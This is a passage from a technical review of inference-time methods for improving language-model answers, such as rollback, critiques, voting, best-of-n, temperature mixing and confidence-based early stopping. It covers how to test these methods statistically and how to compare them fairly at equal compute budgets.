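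*RIPPLE* (2026) found the opposite with coding agents, where the content of a critique clearly mattered. When given at the same point in a run, a critique that identified the problem and suggested a direction raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points. A generic critique of the same length and style raised it by 2.2 points, and one that pointed in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2. Together, the two results suggest that a developer can't assume whether content matters and has to include the control.

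Extra content can also cause the harm. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them when it revised alone and 100 when it also received material from a Mistral model.

Xiao and colleagues used their branches to train a policy that predicts success with and without the query and acts when the query looks worthwhile. In 300 new runs, the policy raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, with 11 rescues and 2 disruptions. A simpler policy, which acted whenever an observation looked faulty, intervened about as often and had 6 rescues and no disruptions. The difference in success between the two policies is one percentage point, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 2.7, so these runs don't settle whether predicting the benefit of acting works better than detecting a fault, although it is a better target in principle.

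### How little 50 tasks can show

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deployment. That is enough to catch a collapse like MiniMax-M2.1's, but not to measure a gain of a few points. If a share $q$ of tasks changes outcome in either direction, and the true effect is near zero, the standard error of the measured effect is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{N}}$$

For Qwen3-8B on HotPotQA, chance alone gives $q = 0.22$. With 50 tasks, the standard error is 6.6 points, so a 95% interval extends about 13 points either way. With the same $q$, a developer would need about 165 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the 5% significance level, about 680 for a 5-point effect and about 1,900 for a 3-point effect.

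The recovery and disruption rates are even less certain than the net effect, because each is estimated from only part of the sample. The percentages from the ALFWorld pilot are consistent with three runs of the 50 tasks, with 16 recoveries among 134 failures and 9 disruptions among 16 successes. On those counts, the 95% interval is about 7% to 19% for the recovery rate and 33% to 77% for the disruption rate. The break-even failure rate could be anywhere from 64%, if both rates are at the favourable ends of their intervals, to 91%, if both are at the unfavourable ends. The observed failure rate of 89% is within that range. If the intervention had no effect, a split at least as favourable as 16 to 9 would occur about 11% of the time. The true uncertainty is greater, because repeated runs of the same task aren't independent.

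The full ALFWorld test confirms this. It also showed a gain for Qwen3-8B, but the gain from rollback fell from 4.7 points in the pilot to between 1.1 and 2.1 points.

Very small counts need smoothing. Reitich adds half an event to the count and one to the total, so a pilot with 5 successes and no disruptions yields a disruption rate of 8% instead of zero.

Repeated runs reduce the noise on a fixed set of tasks. At the median variation Bjarnason and colleagues observed on 500 tasks, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each system, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Comparing systems on a single task takes far more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran coding agents 52 times each on one machine-learning problem. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination of agent and model ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and reliably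 telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

### A test protocol

*Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, calls for tests that change the rule for when to act while keeping the intervention itself the same, and that count both recoveries and disruptions. Combined with the controls above, this gives five versions of each run:

| Version | What it measures |
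|---|---|
| No controller | The failure rate |
| No controller, again | Recoveries and disruptions due to chance |
| The controller | The combined effect of the trigger and the action |
| The same action at random moments, equally often | Whether the trigger's timing matters |
| Neutral text at the trigger's moments | Whether the content of the intervention matters |

For a controller that changes the temperature, the last version isn't needed, and a well-chosen fixed temperature should take its place.

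1. Choose the threshold, wording and limits on one set of tasks, then freeze them. Decide in advance what counts as success and how small a gain would still be worth having.
2. Take new tasks that resemble the intended use, and calculate how many the test needs from the share that change outcome between two unmodified runs.
3. Run all the versions in the same period, on the same hardware and with the same token limits, so that a change in the server or the model doesn't favour one of them. Repeat each version at least three times if the budget allows.
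4. Count runs that time out or give no answer as failures, and record the tokens that every version uses, including those of the monitor.
5. Compare the controller's success rate with the average of all the unmodified runs. Report $r - r_0$ and $d - d_0$ alongside $r$ and $d$, so that readers can see how much is luck.
6. Compute the intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping all the runs of a task together.
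7. At a sample of the trigger's alarms, save the state and draw several continuations with and without the intervention. Do the same at sound steps that the trigger flagged by mistake. These give the gain and the loss for the break-even precision, with an untouched continuation as the baseline.

The random interventions should be spread over the trace in the same way as the controller's, because false alarms are more common early in a trace and interventions may matter more there. Otherwise the comparison measures both how early the controller acts and how well it chooses its moments.

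A sensible rule is to deploy the intervention only if the whole interval for its net effect lies above zero. If the interval includes both a useful gain and a serious loss, the test was too small to decide. A developer who needs an answer sooner can stop the test early if the intervention is doing harm, since a loss of 20 or 30 points shows up within a few dozen tasks.

The result applies to the mix of tasks in the test. Reitich estimated recovery and disruption rates on arithmetic problems of five difficulty levels, then used them to predict accuracy on new problems. When the new problems had the same mix of levels, predictions from rates pooled across levels were off by 0.8 points on average. When the new problems all came from a single level, the error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced that error to 3.8 points.

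## Comparing intervention with resampling

A controller that beats a single plain run may still be a poor use of compute, because the same compute could produce several plain runs. Resampling draws another continuation or a new answer from the same model without adding new information. A new answer can't ruin a good run, because the earlier answer is still available. But the system then has to choose between the answers and may pick a worse one.

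### The rivals and what they need

| Method | What happens | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer | The model starts again from the prompt | A reason to discard the first answer |
| Majority vote | The model writes $n$ answers and the most common one wins | Final answers that a program can compare |
| Best-of-n | The model writes $n$ answers and a scoring rule picks one | A score that is higher for right answers |
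| Rollback | The system deletes the latest step and the model tries it again | A signal that finds the faulty step, and an editable trace |
| Branching | The system follows several continuations from an uncertain point | Token probabilities and a way to score unfinished answers |

Voting works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not for programs, since two correct programs rarely match word for word. In *Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026), Llama-3.2-3B scored 19.6% on a set of programming problems with a vote among five answers and 27.0% with a single greedy answer. Voting also needs at least three answers, because two that disagree are a tie.

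Papers on resampling often report pass@n, the chance that at least one of $n$ answers is right. Users get that accuracy only if something can recognise the right answer, such as a set of software tests or a proof checker. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen3-4B had to count the zeros of $\sin(7\pi \sin(5x))$ between 0 and $2\pi$, and 2 of its 1,024 attempts were right. The problem counts as solved under pass@1,024, but a user who asked once would get the right answer about 0.2% of the time, and a vote over all 1,024 attempts would almost certainly pick a wrong one.

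### Rules for a fair comparison

Intervention and resampling should be compared using the same number of tokens or the same GPU time. Tokens are easier to count, but a token from a verifier with twice as many parameters takes about twice as much compute. The controller's total has to include its monitor, any trial answers and all the text it deletes. *Deep Think with Confidence*, for example, stops traces early and includes the tokens from those traces in its totals.

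The plain model's temperature should also be tuned. In *Test-Time Calibration for Parallel Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, Tang, Chen and Cavallaro (2025) tried 16 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6 on training problems and chose 0.8 for their baseline. Their method, CarBoN, uses half of its attempts to explore. A verifier scores these, and CarBoN uses the best quarter of them to fit a new temperature and a small shift in the model's hidden state for the remaining attempts. They compared CarBoN with ordinary best-of-n using the same verifier and equal numbers of attempts and verifier calls. CarBoN matched best-of-n's accuracy with as few as a quarter of the attempts. Counting attempts leaves out the time needed to fit the settings, so CarBoN's advantage would be somewhat smaller in GPU time.

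Finally, both methods should use the same rule to choose the final answer. Otherwise, gains from better answer selection can be mistaken for gains from the intervention. Yang and colleagues applied the same selector to answers with and without the "wait" cues that SelfStepConf inserts, using 128 answers per question. The selector fits two bell curves to the confidence scores and keeps the answers under the higher-confidence curve. It then removes the answer with the most support in the low-confidence group and takes a weighted vote.

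| Model | Majority vote, no cues | Better selector, no cues | Better selector, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 73.1% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9% | 76.0% | 76.5% |

The better selector added 3.9 and 2.1 points, and the cues added another 0.9 and 0.5. If Yang and colleagues had compared only the first and last columns, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the cues.

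### A worked budget

Suppose a plain answer takes 5,000 tokens and the budget is 45,000 tokens per problem, enough for nine answers. A controlled answer uses 5,000 tokens that the controller keeps, 1,500 for deleted steps and 1,500 for trial answers. Running a verifier takes as much compute as generating another 1,000 tokens. The total is equivalent to 9,000 tokens, so the budget is enough for five controlled answers.

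We assume that attempts at the same problem are independent and that all wrong attempts give the same wrong answer. A vote then succeeds only if more than half of the attempts are right. The last column of the table gives the accuracy that each controlled answer needs for a vote among five of them to match a vote among nine plain ones.

| Accuracy of one plain answer | Selector | Success with nine plain answers | Accuracy needed per controlled answer |
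|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Majority vote | 73.3% | 63.0% |
| 40% | Majority vote | 26.7% | 37.0% |
| 5% | Perfect checker | 37.0% | 8.8% |

In the first row, a gain of three points per answer is enough for the controller to tie with resampling, because going from five votes to nine adds little. In the second row, the controller could make each answer slightly worse and still tie, because the model usually gets this problem wrong and extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

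A perfect checker makes extra attempts much more valuable. When the success rate is low, the controller has to raise it by roughly the same factor as it raises the number of tokens per answer, which is 1.8 here, to match resampling. With a limit of 9,000 tokens, however, the developer can generate only one answer with or without the controller, so the controller is the better choice if it produces any net gain.

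### When more attempts stop helping

Two independent attempts that each succeed 57% of the time would both fail on $0.43^2$, or 18%, of tasks, so at least one would succeed on 82%. Vasudev and colleagues found a figure of only 68% for Qwen3-8B on HotPotQA. The other two agents fell short in the same way:

| Agent | One run | At least one of two, if independent | At least one of two, observed | Correlation between runs |
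|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 82% | 68.0% | 0.55 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 91% | 77.0% | 0.68 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 87% | 75.0% | 0.52 |

The shortfall arises because tasks differ in difficulty. If $p$ is the success rate on a particular task and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all tasks, the chance that two runs both fail is

$$(1-\bar{p})^2 + \text{Var}(p)$$

For Qwen3-8B the variance is $0.32 - 0.185$, or 0.135. The correlation in the table is this variance divided by its largest possible value, $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, which would occur if every task either always succeeded or always failed.

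In one mix of tasks that fits the Qwen3-8B figures, the model always solves 35% of tasks, never solves 21%, and solves the other 44% half the time. With this mix, ten attempts per task would solve 79% of tasks at least once, and so would a thousand. Two runs aren't enough to determine the real mix, so a developer needs more attempts per task to see where the share of tasks solved at least once stops rising.

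A real selector would also capture only part of the gain from a second run. Both runs succeed on 46% of the tasks and exactly one succeeds on 22%. If a selector picks the right run in a share $s$ of those split cases, accuracy is

$$46\% + 22\% \times s$$

Choosing between two plain runs by coin flip gives 57%, the same as a single run. A selector would have to be right 85% of the time to match perfectly timed rollback, which scores 64.7%. But the controllers that Vasudev and colleagues built scored at most 54.7%, which is worse than the coin flip. Vasudev and colleagues recommend choosing among complete runs whenever intervention spoils a larger share of the runs that would have succeeded than it rescues of the runs that would have failed. This is sensible if the developer has a good selector.

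Intervention can help most on tasks that the model keeps failing. Another sample from the same distribution will probably fail too, but a hint can supply a missing fact, and a better model may know how to solve the problem. A different temperature may also help, because it changes the distribution.

### Trying other temperatures

Wu and colleagues tested whether models solve different problems at different temperatures. They used four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about what characters in a story believe. For each problem, they generated 1,024 answers at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, and one greedy answer. The share of problems with at least one correct answer was, on average, 7.3 percentage points higher for the full set than for the 1,024 answers at temperature 0.6.

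That comparison gives the mixture twelve times as many attempts. In one case, Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, Wu and colleagues also drew 13,312 answers at a single temperature, matching the mixture's budget. The answers after the first 1,024 solved no additional problems, while the mixture solved two more of the 30.

The larger sample produced correct answers to additional problems, but Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the reasoning with reference solutions, and it rejected these answers as lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 13,312 random guesses would hit the right one about 13 times.

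Successes this rare make it hard to tell which temperature suits a problem. The problem about zeros had 2 successes in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and none at 0.9. If the true rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, 1,024 attempts would still produce no successes 14% of the time. The two extra AIME problems are therefore modest evidence that temperatures differ in what they can solve. The default temperature of 0.6 also wasn't tuned for so many attempts. In the comparison described earlier, most of the advantage of mixing temperatures disappeared once Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz tuned the fixed temperature to the number of attempts.

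The average accuracy of a single answer was nearly the same at every temperature, so the benefit depends on a checker that can find a rare correct answer. Confidence is a poor substitute for such a checker because it does not reliably separate correct answers from wrong ones on hard problems. Correct answers to easy problems had lower average entropy than wrong ones at temperature 1, but this was not reliably true on a hard problem where 2 of 1,024 answers were correct.

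To save compute, Wu and colleagues stopped sampling once at least 80% of the answers at each temperature agreed and the most common answer was the same at every temperature. They also dropped the lowest temperatures. Together, these changes used 27% to 46% less compute than the full mixture, depending on the model, usually with almost no loss. The clear exceptions were the story questions, where the share solved at least once fell from 55.0% to 42.0% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 92.0% to 86.5% for Qwen3-4B. The smaller model's samples probably often agreed on a wrong answer, which ended the sampling too early.

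### Choosing and stopping by confidence

Without a checker, a system can use the model's token probabilities to score complete answers. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far each next-token distribution is from uniform and average over the answer's $n$ tokens:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \ln\big(V\, p_i(j)\big)$$

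A uniform distribution gives zero, and a sharply peaked one gives a high value because its many unlikely tokens have very negative log probabilities. SelfStepConf's measure uses the same principle but includes only the 20 most likely tokens.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three mathematics benchmarks and one on predicting what a program will output. The figures are averages over the four benchmarks and two sample sizes each, 8 answers and either 32 or 64:

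| How the system chose | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First usable answer | 47.9% |
| Highest self-certainty | 52.7% |
| Majority vote | 56.2% |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 56.5% |

The weighted vote gives an answer ranked $r$ out of $N$ by confidence a weight of $(N-r+1)^p$. With eight answers and $p = 1.2$, the most confident answer counts about 12 times as much as the least confident. Kang and colleagues tried several values of $p$, and the table shows the result for the best one, so the true advantage over a plain vote may be smaller than 0.3 points. Choosing the answer whose traces had the highest average confidence scored 32.9% on MATH with 64 samples, against 63.4% for a plain vote, because a rare wrong answer can win with one very confident trace.

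Confidence is more useful where voting is impossible. On a set of programming problems, choosing the program with the highest self-certainty beat greedy decoding for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the advantage grew with the number of programs sampled. However, greedy decoding generates only one program, so it used far less compute.

*Deep Think with Confidence* also uses confidence to save tokens. After its 16 warm-up traces, it stops any trace whose average confidence over 2,048 tokens falls below a threshold. A strict version sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the warm-up traces and a lenient one at the 10th. Both take a weighted vote and stop drawing traces once one answer has 95% of the weight. The table compares them with a majority vote over 512 complete traces.

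| Model and benchmark | Vote over 512 | Lenient version | Tokens saved | Strict version | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 81.4% | 41% | 86.4% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 70.0% | 24% | 77.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% | 34% | 80.2% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.0% | 56% | 97.9% | 85% |
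| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 93.0% | 32% | 92.0% | 76% |

This is some of the best evidence that a confidence signal is useful, and it comes from a method that inserts no text. With the DeepSeek model, the strict version used 63% fewer tokens than voting at equal accuracy, and the lenient version used 48% fewer. Some of that saving comes from ending the vote once the answers agree, which plain voting could also do, rather than from stopping weak traces.

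The strict version fails when the model is confidently wrong. A related test used only the 10% of complete traces with the most confident endings. On HMMT 2025, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 92.9% to 88.9%.

Even with these savings, the strict version of the method used as many tokens per problem on AIME 2025 as about 160 complete traces from the DeepSeek model.

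### Branching where the model is uncertain

Entropy-informed decoding, or EDEN, uses uncertainty to decide how many continuations to follow. It builds on beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial answers at every token. For each partial answer, EDEN considers the top $B$ next tokens, where

$$B = \max\left(1,\ \text{round}\left(B_{\max} \cdot \frac{H}{\ln V}\right)\right)$$

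With $B_{\max} = 5$, a confident model follows one path and a completely uncertain one follows five. EDEN returns the answer with the highest total log-probability, adjusted for length. Evans and colleagues tested it mainly on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a limit of 400 tokens per answer. HumanEval is the set of programming problems from the voting example, and SciBench contains science questions.

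| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval | SciBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.5% | 27.4% | 27.0% | 4.9% |
| Best-of-5 | 78.2% | 28.2% | 27.0% | 5.2% |
| Majority vote over 5 | 78.7% | 30.8% | 19.6% | 4.1% |
| Beam search, width 3 | 81.5% | 29.2% | 28.8% | 6.9% |
| EDEN | 80.5% | 32.8% | 31.3% | 7.4% |

EDEN beat a vote over five answers on every benchmark, but its lead on MATH500 is only 2 points, and the 95% interval around each of those scores is ±4 points. EDEN made between 598 and 1,018 expansions per problem, compared with 1,200 for beam search. The beam search figure looks like a maximum rather than a measurement, because it is the same on all four benchmarks and is exactly three times the 400-token limit. Beam search may have finished many answers sooner, which would make the real difference in expansions smaller.

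The rule as printed would also rarely branch. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a second branch requires an entropy of at least 3.5 nats, equivalent to an even choice among 34 tokens. The reported number of expansions implies much more frequent branching. Evans and colleagues allow entropy to be calculated over a smaller set of candidate tokens, which may explain the difference. Anyone reimplementing the method should still check how often it branches.

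Evans and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, branching more at high entropy finds more probable continuations than fixed branching with the same total budget. More probable text isn't always more correct, and the method would still select an error the model was confident in. They also note that uneven branching is harder to run in parallel on a GPU, so fewer expansions may not save time. Because of the 400-token limit, it is unclear whether any of this helps with reasoning traces of thousands of tokens.

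### Once-More: rollback with feedback

Rolling back and trying again often reproduces the same mistake, because the model still prefers the same words. Gao, Ng and Wang (2026), in *Once-More*, try to prevent this. Their system checks each sentence as the model finishes it:

1. If the sentence's perplexity is in the top 25% of values from a calibration run, a verifier judges the sentence. The verifier is another copy of the same model.
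2. If the verifier rejects the sentence, the system deletes it and adds a short piece of advice to the context.
3. While the model rewrites the sentence, the system lowers the probability of the words it chose before, especially the uncertain ones, and raises the alternatives.
4. If the new sentence also fails, the system goes back further, in case the error began earlier.

When the third step lowered a word's probability only at its original position, the model sometimes wrote "Got it!" and then repeated the rejected sentence, shifted by a few tokens. It could keep doing this until it ran out of tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 23.3%, below the 26.7% of the model alone. The final version also lowers the word's probability at nearby positions.

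These are the results for Qwen3-14B with its thinking mode off, averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark | Model alone | Self-Refine | Once-More |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 28.8% | 36.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| LiveBench reasoning | 44.0% | 46.5% | 52.5% |
| GPQA | 48.0% | 49.2% | 55.6% |

These gains are larger than those of most controllers, and both parts of the correction contributed. On AIME 2024, the score was 33.3% with the advice alone and 30.3% with the changed probabilities alone. A better verifier helped a weak model most. Qwen3-4B scored 16.7% when it checked its own work and 33.3% when the 14-billion-parameter model checked it, higher than the larger model's score alone.

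Gao and colleagues don't compare Once-More with a majority vote or best-of-n. On AIME it used 17% to 21% fewer tokens than Self-Refine, but Self-Refine ran up to three rounds of criticism and rewriting, so the tokens Once-More used might have been enough to generate several plain answers. In the self-certainty experiments, a vote over only eight answers raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH from 49.1% to 58.6%. That is a different model and benchmark, but the gain is about as large as Once-More's, so it's unclear whether Once-More would beat a vote that used the same number of tokens.

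The perplexity formula that Once-More prints for its trigger rises with confidence, although the paper describes it as a measure of uncertainty. The formula averages the negative log-probabilities of the top five tokens and takes the exponential. This gives 5 if the five tokens have 20% each, but about 120 if one token has 99% and the other four share the rest equally. With only the top token, the formula works as intended, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was about the same as with five. Either the software uses a different formula or the choice of sentences to check matters little on that benchmark.

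One experiment does not fairly compare checking during generation with checking at the end, though its results seem to favour checking during generation. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 36.6% with one-sentence units and 26.7% with 128-sentence units, which was no better than the model alone. The published algorithm never checks the first unit, so with 128-sentence units, any answer of up to 128 sentences goes unchecked. A fair test would give the same verifier the complete answer and let the model try again with the same advice.

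### Choosing between them

Before building a controller, a developer can run the plain model eight or more times on about 100 typical tasks, at a well-chosen temperature. The results show how many tasks always fail, how many vary and how much a vote would gain. The choice then depends on four things:

1. **Budget.** If there is compute for only one answer, resampling is out and the controller only has to beat a single plain run, within whatever extra cost the budget allows. With enough for three or more answers, it has to beat a vote or best-of-n. Stopping traces by comparison with a warm-up set makes sense only with dozens of answers or more.
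2. **Verifier.** With a reliable checker, draw answers until one passes, and spread later attempts over several temperatures. Without one, vote if the answers are comparable. If they aren't, measure how often a confidence score or trained verifier picks the right answer from a pair in which only one is right. If it does no better than a coin flip, extra answers are wasted.
3. **Latency.** Separate answers can run in parallel, so a vote takes about as long as its slowest answer if the hardware has room. Rollback and written feedback happen in sequence and make the user wait. On a device that can run only one answer at a time, a controller with little overhead is more attractive.
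4. **Repeated failure.** If several attempts fail a checker, or their answers are scattered with no clear winner, stop sampling with the same settings. Try another temperature if a checker is available, and otherwise give a hint, call a tool or switch to a better model. Agreement on a wrong answer looks just like success from the outside, so audit a sample of unanimous answers too.

If intervention still looks worthwhile, the developer can use it only on tasks where the first few plain answers failed or disagreed. The controller then can't introduce errors or extra computation on tasks the model already solves reliably.
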